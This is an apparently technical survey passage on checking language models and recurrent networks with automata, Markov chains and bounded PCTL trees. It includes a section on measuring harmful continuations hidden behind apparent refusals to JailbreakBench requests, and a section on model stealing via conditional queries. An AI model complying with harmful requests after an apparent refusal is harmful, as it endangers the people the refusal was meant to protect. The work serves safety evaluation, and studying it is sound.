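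Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022) adapted this to recurrent classifiers in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*. Each time L* proposes a DFA, their program looks for a forbidden string that the DFA accepts. If it finds one, it runs the string on the network. If the network also accepts the string, the violation is real and the search ends. Otherwise, L* uses the string as a counterexample to improve the DFA. If the DFA accepts no forbidden string, the program samples strings and looks for one that the network accepts but the DFA rejects. It reports that the network meets the requirement only if it finds none.

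The requirement thus guides the learning. In the top-2 example, the ban on bb leads directly to bbb, a counterexample that generated text never supplies. The program also ignores permitted strings that the DFA accepts and the network rejects, because they cannot hide a violation.

For a comparison of methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five letters. They derived 138 requirements by making some of the rejecting states in these DFAs accepting, so a network could violate a requirement only by misclassifying strings. Each run had a limit of ten minutes:

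| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling only | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

The property-directed method was much faster than the others, and its final DFAs had 26 states on average, compared with 319 when extraction came first. But random sampling found at least 13 violations that the property-directed method missed. Its average time implies that at most four of its runs reached the time limit, so it must have declared the network correct in at least nine cases where sampling found a violation. This is consistent with its guarantee, which allowed violations in up to 0.05% of sampled strings.

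The way the program samples strings also affects how many violations it finds. In a second comparison, with a 300-second limit, it found 109 violations when it drew strings from the proposed DFA and 94 when it drew letters at random. A search guided by the network's scores found only 30.

A DFA can also show that a violation is part of a pattern. In one case, the counterexample was abcee, and reading abce led the DFA round a loop. The researchers repeated the loop up to 100 times, and the network accepted all the resulting forbidden strings. They found such patterns for 81 of the 109 violations.

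Khmelnitsky and colleagues also used the method to test robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change its label. For common measures of change, such as the number of symbols inserted, deleted and replaced, a DFA can describe all strings within a given distance of an input. On two simple languages, a check took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24 seconds for random sampling. All the networks passed with a permitted error of 1%. This is weak evidence of safety against an attacker, because an attacker would search for the rare exceptions instead of sampling at random.

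### Learning only the violations

*On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, Visca and Yovine, 2020) proposed learning a DFA for the forbidden strings that the network accepts, instead of a DFA for the network itself. When L* queries a string, the program answers yes only if the network accepts it and the requirement forbids it. If the network meets the requirement, the answer is always no, and the correct DFA needs only one state, which rejects, however complicated the network is.

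The requirement can be a DFA, a grammar for nested brackets or even a second network, because the program only tests it on one string at a time. In one experiment, Mayr and colleagues found that two networks met the same requirement but were not equivalent, because only one accepted the empty string.

If L* returns a DFA that accepts anything, at least one query returned yes, so the network certainly violates the requirement. Other strings that the DFA accepts may not be violations, since the DFA only approximates the set of violations.

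If the DFA accepts nothing, the result is a PAC guarantee (probably approximately correct). With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a sampled string is a violation is at most ε. For this, the program's i-th equivalence test must use at least

mᵢ = (1/ε) · (i ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

sampled strings. If a DFA is wrong about more than a share ε of strings, it passes a test with m samples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). With mᵢ samples, this is at most δ/2ⁱ. Adding up over all tests gives a total of at most δ, however many DFAs L* proposes.

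With ε and δ both 0.01, the second test needs 100 × (1.386 + 4.605) = 599.1, rounded up to 600 strings. With both at 0.001 it needs 8,295, and with both at 0.0001 it needs 105,967. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra strings, but a tenfold smaller error requires ten times as many.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues use nearly the same formula for the property-directed method, but their formula for random sampling requires far more strings than necessary. With their settings of 0.0005 for both parameters, random sampling would need 16.6 million strings to pass a network. About 15,200 strings without a violation would give the same assurance, so their comparison makes random sampling look worse at confirming requirements than it is.

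If L* reaches a size limit before its DFA passes a test, Mayr and colleagues can still bound the error, but less tightly. With ε and δ at 0.01, five disagreements in the last test raise the bound from 1% to about 6%.

### Results of on-the-fly checking

Every on-the-fly run passed the cruise controller network, taking half a second or less on average. For a network that classified DNA sequences, every attempt at full extraction timed out, but the on-the-fly check confirmed a requirement about the composition of a six-letter region. This took 5 seconds with 600 sampled strings and about 14 minutes with 105,967.

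On-the-fly checking takes longer when the network violates a requirement. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on click sequences from an online shop and deliberately included forbidden ones, such as buying with an empty cart. The network classified all test sequences correctly, but on-the-fly checking found violations of both requirements. Completing the DFA of violations took between 100 and 430 seconds on average, compared with 8 to 36 seconds for extracting a DFA of the whole network. The DFA of violations also suggested the cause, since it showed that the network accepted a purchase with an empty cart whenever the user had viewed the product list in an open session.

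One experiment used a language model trained on normal logs from Hadoop, a system that stores files across many computers. The model predicted which of 29 message types would come next, and a classifier counted a log as normal if the model gave it a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁷. Thirteen of the message types never occurred in the training logs, so a log that contains one should count as abnormal. In a test on 33,600 logs, the classifier classified no abnormal logs as normal. But on-the-fly checking found logs with unseen message types that it classified as normal, the first after a few seconds.

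Repeated runs can give different results. A network for two types of brackets classified 99.6% of its validation strings correctly. With ε set to 0.005, four of five runs found no violation and ended within hundredths of a second, while the fifth found one after 90 seconds. All five results can be consistent with the guarantee, because the violations may be rarer than 0.5%.

### What a pass guarantees

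The bound ε applies only to strings from the distribution used in the test. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' basic sampler draws each letter with equal probability and stops with a fixed probability at each step. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this would produce gibberish, so passing the test would give almost no evidence about ordinary text. To support a claim about a model's output, the test strings should come from the model itself, with the same prompts and sampling settings that are used in practice.

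The bound also applies to the joint probability that a string is forbidden and the network accepts it. A network that accepts only one sampled string in a thousand, as a classifier for rare events might, satisfies a bound of 0.01 even if everything it accepts is forbidden. To show that most accepted strings are permitted, the test would have to sample from those strings.

When on-the-fly checking ends with an empty DFA, it provides the same statistical evidence as plain random testing, namely that a certain number of sampled strings contained no violation. The property-directed method doesn't give a stronger bound either. These methods are better than random testing at finding violations, because L* queries strings that random sampling would rarely produce, and they also describe the violations with a DFA.

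### How a good compression can change the verdict

Requirements for a language model often concern probabilities. Suppose at most 10% of strings may contain bb. The two-state example meets this requirement, since the pattern query gave a probability of 3/38, or 0.079. The best one-state automaton for compression gives 2/13, or 0.154, so an analyst who checked it instead would wrongly reject the example.

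The same automaton can also pass a model that should fail. Suppose at most 35% of strings may contain ab. The equations for this pattern give 0.38 for the example and 0.302 for the one-state automaton:

| Requirement | Two-state example | One-state automaton |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% of strings contain bb | 7.9%, met | 15.4%, violated |
| At most 35% of strings contain ab | 38.0%, violated | 30.2%, met |

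Both requirements concern the order of the symbols, which the automaton ignores even though it is the best of its size for compression.

Checking a counterexample against the network is harder here because no single string violates a limit on probability. The counterexample is a set of forbidden strings whose total probability exceeds the limit. An analyst can use the network to compute the probability of each string and add them up. For the false alarm about bb, the sum would never exceed 0.079, but this shows that the alarm is false only if the analyst can also bound the probability of the strings not yet checked. The false pass for ab produces no counterexample to check.

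A tight bound on total variation would make the verdict reliable. The one-state automaton gives a probability of 0.154, but its KL divergence of 0.171 guarantees only that the total variation is at most 0.29, so the true value could be as high as 0.45. Even automaton B, the close approximation from the earlier comparison, is not close enough to prove that the example meets the 10% limit, although its verdict is correct. It gives bb a probability of 0.083, and its total variation from the example is 0.040, so the true value could be between 0.043 and 0.123.

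### From one-layer transformers to weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to get such a bound for transformers. They rewrite a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network, convert the network into a WFA, and apply their statistical test.

Attention computes a weighted average. Each token i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and the last token also has a query q. The output of the layer is

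h = Σ vᵢ exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

The recurrent version reads the tokens one by one and stores two quantities. The first, g, is the logarithm of the denominator so far. The second, f, is a vector that it updates as follows:

fᵢ = vᵢ · exp(q · kᵢ − gᵢ) + fᵢ₋₁ · exp(gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ)

After the last token, the construction mistakenly divides f by exp(g). Omitting the division corrects the error, because the update already keeps f as a normalised average. Suppose two tokens have values 2 and 4 and both have q · k = 0. Their weights are equal, so attention gives 3. The update also gives f = 3, but g is ln 2, so the final division changes the result to 1.5.

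The query is a more serious problem because it belongs to the last token, yet the recurrence uses it from the first step. When another token arrives, the query changes and the program must restart both sums. The program therefore doesn't fit Agarwal and colleagues' definition of a recurrent network, which computes its new state only from the old state and the current symbol.

A different construction would work for the simplified transformer. This transformer has one layer and no information about positions, so its output depends only on the last token and on how often each token has occurred. A recurrent network can update these counts as it reads. But the counts can grow without limit, so this construction does not give a finite automaton. The counts are also no longer sufficient once the transformer has several layers or uses positions.

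The conversion to a WFA is a form of spectral learning that uses only the model's values on strings. The transformer can supply these directly, so the recurrent network isn't needed. The method uses all strings of up to θ tokens as both prefixes and suffixes. If there are k such strings, it evaluates the model about k² times to fill the Hankel matrix, and the singular value decomposition takes time proportional to k³. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and θ = 2, k is about 2.5 billion and the matrix has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries.

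If the matrix has rank r and the WFA has r states, the WFA is exact for all strings of up to θ tokens. Otherwise, Agarwal and colleagues bound the error for each string in terms of the error in the low-rank matrix. Verification requires the sum of these errors over all k strings, which can be billions of times larger than the error for one string. For strings longer than θ tokens, their proof bounds the probability under the target distribution but not the WFA's values, which could be large.

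The values also have to be string probabilities, so the simplified transformer's output is not suitable. This output is a single number per string, computed from the final attention vector. For the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, attention averages identical values, so the number is the same for every length. No probability distribution can give infinitely many strings the same positive probability. One would have to use the product of the next-token probabilities instead.

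### The test for closeness

The test compares samples from the unknown model with one known WFA, such as the output of the conversion. It chooses a length θ that the WFA's strings exceed with probability below ε/3, and rejects the model if more than ε/3 of its samples are longer than θ. A standard test for finite sets then compares the two distributions on the k strings no longer than θ. Agarwal and colleagues claim that, with high probability, the whole procedure accepts every model whose distance from the WFA (twice the total variation) is below ε and rejects every model whose distance is above ε.

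No test with a fixed number of samples can reliably pass every model within ε of the WFA and fail every model farther away, because the thresholds for passing and failing are the same. For example, suppose the model is a coin, the WFA is a fair coin, and ε = 0.1. A coin that shows heads with probability 0.54995 should pass, and one with probability 0.55005 should fail. Telling them apart takes tens of millions of tosses, and the number grows without limit as the two probabilities approach 0.55.

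The finite test inside the procedure accepts distances below ε/3, rejects distances above ε, and may accept distances in between. After acceptance, the distance can therefore be as much as ε on the shorter strings and about 2ε/3 on the longer ones, or about 5ε/3 in total. The probabilities of any set of strings may then differ by up to about 5ε/6 instead of ε/2.

The formula for θ also contains an error. It uses the logarithm of 1 − ρ, where ρ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the automaton's total transition matrix. A larger ρ means longer strings, but the formula gives a smaller θ. In the two-state example, where ρ is 0.7, setting ε = 0.02 gives a length of at most 10, and longer strings have a probability of 0.022, more than three times the permitted 0.0067. A length of 14 is needed. Replacing 1 − ρ with ρ gives 30, which is more than enough.

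Even with these corrections, the test is expensive. The number of samples is proportional to

√k / ε² + (k / ln k) · ln(1/δ)

With θ = 14, the two-state example has k = 32,767 strings. For ε = 0.02 and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 470,000 samples, up to a constant factor. It requires this many because its bound covers every set of strings at once. To check only that at most 10% of strings contain bb, counting matches in 10,000 samples is enough. The expected share of matches is 0.079, for which a standard inequality gives an upper limit of 0.094 with 99% confidence.

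The approach requires too much computation for a real vocabulary. Even for texts of at most ten tokens, √k is about 3 × 10²³. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential growth has kept them from implementing the approach on real transformers. They suggest reducing the computation by using random sketches of the Hankel matrix and special structure in attention.

### Other approaches in 2026

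Some researchers verify the network directly, without extracting an automaton. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, compute ranges for the values inside a recurrent network when its input varies slightly. They split the ranges that cause the largest errors, at the time steps that matter most for the result. A successful check is a proof about the network itself, but it covers only small changes to a given input, and the experiments used image and pen-stroke data.

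For agents built on language models, the surrogate often describes the agent's actions instead of its text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models whose states record the task, the memory and the history of tool calls, with labels such as whether the user has logged in or private data has leaked. An algorithm forms the product of this model with an automaton for the forbidden behaviour, as in the four-step procedure. One system in the survey, ProbGuard, learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and uses PAC bounds to warn of unsafe states. Modelling actions instead of text keeps the alphabet small, but the model can miss dangers that its states don't record.

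*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from the language model's own probabilities, following the model's continuations forward and leaving out those below a probability threshold. A theorem bounds the resulting error, so the analyst doesn't have to use samples to estimate how much the chain differs from the network.

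## Checking probabilities over a bounded set of continuations

An extracted automaton must approximate the language model on every text, which makes it hard to keep both small and accurate. Many requirements cover far fewer texts, such as the first few tokens a model will write after one prompt. An analyst can check these requirements without extracting an automaton, by building a tree of the prompt's most likely continuations for a few steps and calculating on it with the network's own probabilities.

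### "Eventually" and "always"

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state. Its transitions have no symbols, unlike those of a PDFA, but its states can have labels such as "contains bb". Text generation is a Markov chain if each state is the whole text so far. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes an entire language model as an equivalent finite-state chain, but that chain is far too large to build, so the analyst builds only a small part of it.

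Requirements on Markov chains are often written in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Two kinds of formula are enough here:

P≤0.1 (F bb)

P≥0.9 (G no bb)

F means "eventually", so the first formula requires the probability that the chain ever reaches a text containing bb to be at most 0.1. G means "always", so the second requires the probability that no text along the way contains bb to be at least 0.9. The two-state example satisfies both, with probabilities of 0.079 and 0.921. The formulas are equivalent because bb either appears at some point or never does.

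A PCTL formula is either true or false, but *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) uses "PCTL query" to mean a request for the probability itself, which model checkers can also compute.

### How LLMChecker builds the tree

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, present a program called LLMChecker. The user supplies a prompt, a PCTL query and a function that gives each text a whole-number score, for example for how strongly it leans towards male or female terms. Three settings limit the tree: a probability threshold α, a maximum number of branches k and a length L. The program then works as follows:

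1. Run the language model on the current text and keep the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least α, but never keep more than k tokens.
2. Create a state for each longer text, with its score, and give the transition to it the model's original probability.
3. Send the remaining probability to a terminal state that represents all discarded continuations.
4. Repeat this for every new text until the texts are L tokens longer than the prompt.
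5. Write the chain in the language of PRISM, a model checker, and pass it to another model checker, Storm, which computes the answer to the query.

For example, suppose we want the probability that bb appears within three symbols in the two-state automaton, with α = 0.9, k = 3 and L = 3. In q0, the program keeps all three options because a and b together reach only 0.8. In q1, it discards b because the end (0.5) and a (0.4) already reach 0.9. This removes a probability of 0.03 after the text b and 0.015 after ab. No text left in the tree contains bb, so the program computes a probability of 0. The true probability is 0.045, equal to the total discarded.

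### Results and cost

Gross and colleagues continued the prompt "The player won because" by five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, and asked for the probability of male and of female terms. The states and times in this table are for the query about male terms:

| Model | States | Time | Male terms | Female terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 2 seconds | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
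| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 45 minutes | 0.0020 | 0.0001 |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 55 minutes | 0.0224 | 0.0011 |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 9 hours | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 13 hours | 0.0365 | 0.0030 |

BERT's automaton has eleven states, as many as a tree with a single continuation would have: one for the prompt, five for longer texts and five for discarded probability mass. BERT's zero therefore means only that this one continuation contains no gendered term. The other probabilities are also surprisingly low, given that "he" is an obvious next word, perhaps because the scoring function doesn't count pronouns.

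For Mistral-7B, building the tree took over six hours, during which the program ran the network on about 20,000 texts, one at a time. Storm then took almost seven more hours. It probably spent most of that time constructing the chain from its PRISM description, since the final calculation should be quick. A tree has no loops, so one pass from the leaves back to the prompt is enough.

A second experiment tested for copied text with the prompt "Lolita, light of my life,", the opening of Nabokov's novel. With α = 0.9 and k = 5, the probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was 0.06 for Gemma-2B and 0.33 for Gemma-7B. Small changes to a prompt could also affect the results. Replacing "player" with "athlete" or "champ" led to male terms more often than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock" did.

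### How much probability the tree leaves out

Gross and colleagues call their results exact, which is correct for the truncated tree. For the full model, the probability of an "eventually" property lies in a range:

computed value ≤ true value ≤ computed value + discarded mass

The lower limit holds because every text in the tree has the probability the model assigns it. The upper limit covers the worst case, in which every discarded continuation would have satisfied the property, as bb would have.

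If the cap k never takes effect, the tree keeps at least a share α of the probability at each step, and so at least α^L overall. This guarantee weakens quickly with length:

| Threshold α | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.2% | 0.00000002% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |

The tree often keeps more than the guaranteed minimum, because the last token it adds usually takes the total above α. In the two-state example, it keeps 95.5%, while the guaranteed minimum is 0.9³, or 72.9%. But the guarantee fails when the cap takes effect. With k = 2, the program also has to discard the end symbol in q0, and the tree keeps only 58.1%.

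For Mistral-7B, the tree is guaranteed to cover at best 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the probability. The true probability of male terms could therefore be anywhere between 0.0365 and 0.71, and that of female terms between 0.003 and 0.68. Gross and colleagues conclude that the model is biased towards men, but the tree shows this only for the model's most likely continuations. Even the 33% is doubtful, because the numbers of states and transitions imply that the program kept about 12 tokens per text on average, so it probably reached the cap of 15 often.

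The comparison on "Lolita" has the same weakness. The tree may have discarded up to 41% of the probability, or more if the cap took effect, so the true value for Gemma-2B could be 0.47 or higher. Storm could have computed how much was actually discarded with one more query, which might have been little enough to settle the comparison. The weakest guarantee was in a ten-token readability test with α = 0.6, where the tree might have kept as little as 0.6% of the probability.

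Gross and colleagues also varied the settings for Gemma-2B on a shorter version of the "player" query. With α = 0.9 and practically no cap, the chain had 9,637 states and the result was 0.005. A cap of nine tokens reduced the chain to 499 states and the result to 0.004. Without the cap, the program needed about 28 tokens per text to reach 90% of the probability, whereas the Gemma models had needed only their three most likely tokens on average across 153 ordinary prompts. An average over prompts can therefore poorly predict the size of a particular tree.

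The tree leaves nothing out when the deployed sampler itself discards everything outside the top k tokens and the threshold α, because those continuations can never occur. If the analyst rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 at each step, the chain describes the sampler's output exactly. In the two-state example with α = 0.9, the answer of 0 for bb is correct for such a sampler. LLMChecker doesn't rescale, so that its transitions keep the language model's own probabilities.

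### Narrowing the range

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, the same three researchers proved that the range holds for properties of completed texts. As with an extracted automaton, finding a violation is more conclusive than finding none, because the computed probability may be zero just because the tree left the violations out.

The newer program keeps every token with a probability of at least 0.5% and abandons a text when its total probability falls below 0.01%. It records separately how much probability it lost to unlikely tokens, to the length limit and to texts with an invalid form. If no continuation can repair an invalid text, that text cannot satisfy the property, so the upper limit can leave out its probability. To narrow the range further, the program expands the most probable discarded branches until the remaining discarded probability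 is small enough or the budget runs out.

The main test was a small GPT-2 model with a 53-token vocabulary that plans how to manufacture a part, given features such as its shape and surface finish. Trained on 15% of the data, the model produced the correct plan for every test part under greedy decoding, but it assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects. For models trained on less data, the most likely of these plans broke the rule that shaping operations come first and finishing operations last.

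Checking takes much less computation when the alphabet is small and the model is confident. The average chain had 934 states for a model trained on 1% of the data and 16 for a model trained on 10%. The researchers checked 37,554 chains on a single Apple computer. They also applied the method to a molecule generator with a vocabulary about 50 times larger.

BEAVER, the program that supplied bounds for pattern queries, doesn't need α or k because it always expands the most likely unfinished text first. Wadhwa and colleagues require the program to resolve every text with a probability above a tolerance ε, and they prove that no other method can do this with fewer runs of the network.

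An analyst who has set a limit on the probability of a violation can stop once both bounds are on the same side of it. For bb in the two-state example, the earlier bounds of 0.077 and 0.100 prove that the model breaks a limit of 5% and meets a limit of 15%, but they don't settle whether it meets a limit of 9%. In tests of privacy, code security and toxic language, BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method that also gives sound bounds.

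### Harmful continuations behind a refusal

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMChecker's tree to measure how likely a model is to answer a harmful request that it appears to refuse. Its method, Bounded Continuation Analysis, expands all texts of the same length together on a graphics processor, so a tree of depth L needs only L rounds of network runs, although the tree can be just as large as LLMChecker's. A judge, usually another language model, then labels the text at each leaf as harmful or safe, and the program adds up the probabilities of the harmful texts.

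The researchers gave four open-weight models the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, without modifying them. Under greedy decoding, none of the models gave a harmful answer. The bounded harmful probability was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.211 for Mistral-7B. A test based on one greedy answer per request would rate all four models as equally safe, although Mistral-7B assigns about a fifth of its probability to openings that the judge labels harmful.

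The settings make these figures hard to compare with the full models. The trees were eight tokens deep, with α = 0.99 and a cap of k = 2 tokens at each step. Without the cap, they would keep at least 92% of the probability, but the cap takes effect whenever the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below 0.99. If that total were 0.9 at every step, the tree would keep only 43%. The figures are therefore lower bounds, provided that the judge is right, and models with low figures may have other harmful continuations outside the tree.

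Eight tokens are about six English words, which is too short for most harmful answers. The judge has to classify an answer from an opening such as "Here are the steps you need to", after which the model could still refuse or write something harmless. It may also label an answer safe because it opens with a refusal, even if the model would then give the harmful information. The method therefore comes closer to measuring how likely a model is to start complying than how likely it is to give a harmful answer.

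A deeper tree would help, but its size grows exponentially with depth. With two branches per step, eight tokens give at most 256 texts, while 30 tokens give about a billion.

The judge's errors can also be larger than the probability being measured. If the judge wrongly flagged openings with a total probability of 1%, a model that never complied would score 0.01, more than twice the figure for either Qwen model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that all their probabilities depend on the choice of judge. One of their judges, Qwen2.5-7B, is also one of the four models tested.

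BEAVER's bounds depend on a judge in the same way. Wadhwa and colleagues require the judge to be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same response the same label. This makes the result repeatable, but the label can still be wrong every time. This is much less of a problem when a simple program can test the requirement, such as whether a response contains a listed email address.

### Markov chains from clustered hidden states

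Other methods build a Markov chain that covers texts of any length by grouping the network's internal vectors into a limited number of states. This resembles the early extraction methods for recurrent networks. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each token, a seven-billion-parameter Llama model produces 131,072 internal numbers. LUNA compresses these vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. It then groups the compressed vectors into states, by clustering or by dividing the space into a grid, and counts how often sample texts move from one state to another.

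Song and colleagues use the chain to detect abnormal behaviour, such as false answers. Each state's score is the average truthfulness of the sample answers that pass through it, and a new answer's score is the average of its states' scores. In one example, a model claimed that water vapour is denser than air. The answer scored 0.04, and the chain entered an abnormal state at the word "denser".

How well this works depends heavily on the settings. Song and colleagues tried 180 combinations of compression, grouping and type of model, including HMMs as well as Markov chains. For each combination, they tested whether transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal texts. They did in 20% to 64% of the combinations, depending on the task and the language model. That is well above the 5% expected by chance, but a statistically significant difference can still be too small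 to identify individual texts.

These chains can't replace the bounded tree for checking probabilities. Two texts in the same cluster may have very different continuations, and nothing limits the resulting error. The transitions also have no tokens on them, so the chain can't answer a query about a phrase. Finally, the probabilities come from counts. *ProbGuard* (2025), which learns a similar chain for the actions of AI agents, warns that sparse or biased data can make reachable states appear unreachable.

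Later work has mostly kept to detection. *PoLLMgraph* (2024) uses Markov models and hidden Markov models over clustered states to find hallucinations with only a few labelled examples. In *ReGA*, Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) criticise LUNA for needing hundreds to millions of states. They use only the directions in the internal vectors that best separate safe texts from harmful ones, which reduces the chain to between 8 and 64 states. They score a text by combining the share of safe examples in its most recent states with the probability, estimated from safe texts, of the transitions between those states.

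ReGA separated safe from harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.975, averaged over six language models. AUROC is the chance that a random safe prompt scores higher than a random harmful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Using only the states gave an AUROC of 0.920, and using only the transitions gave 0.865. Much of the performance therefore comes from classifying individual states rather than from the chain. ReGA recognised 87% of harmful texts from other datasets on average, but only 53% for Koala, the weakest of the six models.

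## Model stealing by extraction

Query-based extraction requires only a model's answers to chosen inputs, whereas clustering hidden states requires access to the network's internal vectors. Anyone who can query a model can therefore try to copy it, and the model's owner receives much the same queries from them as from an auditor.

Someone stealing a model may want its behaviour, its parameters or facts about its training data. An extracted automaton copies only the behaviour. It doesn't reveal the parameters, because different parameters can define the same distribution. In the two-state example, the original matrices and the spectral matrices do so. Facts about training data can leak without anyone copying the model, as when ReLM found working web addresses in GPT-2's output.

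Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, mention two other uses of copying. Owners can transfer a large model's knowledge to a smaller one, and testers can search a copy for vulnerabilities, which stolen models often inherit from the original. Liu and Moitra prove that, for a certain class of language models, completions alone are enough to efficiently build a copy that accurately reproduces the original's behaviour.

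### Conditional queries and rank

The proof uses a form of access introduced in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023). All strings have the same length T, and shorter strings can be padded to reach it. In a conditional query, the learner chooses a history h, the beginning of a string, and receives a random continuation f with probability Pr[f | h]. A text-completion interface offers nearly the same access. The paper also studies a stronger form, in which the learner chooses both h and f and receives the exact value of Pr[f | h].

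Even with such queries, nobody can efficiently copy a model that behaves in an unrelated way after every history, so the theorem assumes that the model has low rank. Each length t has a table with a column for every history h of t symbols, a row for every continuation f, and entries Pr[f | h]. The model has rank at most r if every such table has rank at most r. At each length, the continuation probabilities after any history are then a weighted sum of those after r fixed histories. The table is closely related to the Hankel matrix, but its entries for each history are the Hankel values divided by that history's probability.

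An HMM with S states has rank at most S. Given the current hidden state, the continuation no longer depends on the history, so

Pr[f | h] = Σ Pr[f | s] · Pr[s | h]

where the sum runs over the S states. The first factor fills a table with S columns and the second a table with S rows. The product of two such tables has rank at most S.

The earlier model that flips a coin and then emits only a's has two hidden states, heads and tails:

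| History | Probability of heads | Probability of tails | Probability of ending next |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| aa | 0.059 | 0.941 | 0.235 |

The last row is −0.47 times the first plus 1.47 times the second. The same weights give the probability of every longer continuation, so two histories are enough to describe the model, although no PDFA can represent it.

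### Why ordinary samples are not enough

Copying a low-rank model is much harder for someone who can only read its output. Kakade and colleagues explain why with the noisy parity problem. A model outputs T − 1 random bits, then a final bit that shows whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd. The final bit is wrong with a fixed probability. An HMM with 4T states can generate such strings, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find the secret positions from samples. Statistics about a few bits at a time contain no information about these positions.

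Conditional queries make the problem easy. The learner requests the last bit after a history whose only 1 is at position i. Apart from the noise, the answer is 1 exactly when position i is secret. With 100 positions and an error probability of 20%, the learner can find all the secret positions with more than 99.9% confidence by querying each position 51 times, or 5,100 queries in total. An exhaustive search would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of positions.

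L* benefits similarly from membership queries, and Kakade and colleagues describe their algorithms as generalisations of L*. When exact probabilities are available, the algorithm keeps a set of histories and a set of continuations for each length, much like the rows and columns of L*. It uses these to compute a matrix for each symbol and position. Multiplying the matrices for a string's symbols gives the string's probability, so the copy is a WFA whose matrices depend on the position.

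The algorithm then samples strings from the model and compares the copy's predictions with the true probabilities. If they differ on a string, it uses that string to improve its sets of histories and continuations. This check would have caught the earlier failure of spectral learning on the two-state example, where it returned a one-state automaton that gives the string bb a value of 0.084 instead of the true probability of 0.015.

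When only random continuations are available, the guarantee of Kakade and colleagues also depends on a property they call fidelity. Fidelity can be very low if an important history is rare, or if its continuations are nearly a weighted sum of those of other histories. The algorithm then needs too many samples to detect the difference. Noisy parity and the HMMs that earlier methods could learn have high enough fidelity, but for some HMMs it is exponentially small. Kakade and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for all low-rank models.

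### Copying any low-rank model

Liu and Moitra answered this question by removing the fidelity assumption. Let the model have rank S, an alphabet of O symbols, strings of length T and a permitted error η. With probability at least 1 − η, their algorithm finds a distribution within total variation distance η of the model. Its running time and number of conditional queries are polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The copyist can then generate any amount of text from the copy without querying the original again.

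The algorithm first estimates next-symbol probabilities by repeating queries with the same history. It estimates each distribution once and reuses it, so that all the estimates belong to a single consistent distribution. The errors can add up along a string, so to keep the total error within 0.05 for a text of 500 tokens, each next-token distribution may be wrong by at most 0.0001. Estimating a fair coin's probability of heads that accurately takes about 25 million tosses, so the algorithm can need a very large number of queries even though that number is polynomial.

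Next, the algorithm chooses a basis, a small set of histories from which it can express the others. In the coin model, the histories a and aa would be a poor basis. The distribution after the empty history equals 3.125 times the distribution after a, minus 2.125 times the distribution after aa, so if both estimates are wrong by 0.01, the result can be wrong by 0.05. The empty history and a run of ten a's are a better basis, because the histories in between all have coefficients from 0 to 1.

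A barycentric spanner of a collection of vectors is a subset whose weighted sums, with coefficients between −1 and 1, include every vector in the collection. Any finite collection in an S-dimensional space has one with at most S members. Liu and Moitra's algorithm samples histories of each length and selects at most S of them. Weighted sums of the selected histories' continuation probabilities, with coefficients below a fixed limit, approximate those of almost every history the model is likely to produce.

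There are too many continuations to store a probability for each, so the algorithm samples a polynomial number of them from the average of the distributions it needs to compare. For each history, it records the probabilities of the sampled continuations in a vector and rescales them to correct for the sampling. These shorter vectors approximately preserve the distances between weighted sums of the original distributions.

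To generate text, the copy represents the history so far as a weighted sum of the basis histories. It computes the next-symbol distribution from this sum, draws a symbol, and switches to the basis for the next length. If it used a fixed matrix for this switch, as a WFA does, the coefficients and errors could grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The copy could avoid large coefficients by replacing its estimate with the nearest weighted sum whose coefficients are small. But if "nearest" means the smallest total variation distance, the error may double at each step. The new estimate is at least as close to the old one as the true distribution is, but it may lie in the opposite direction, which can put it twice as far from the true distribution as the old estimate was. After 20 doublings, the error would be about a million times as large.

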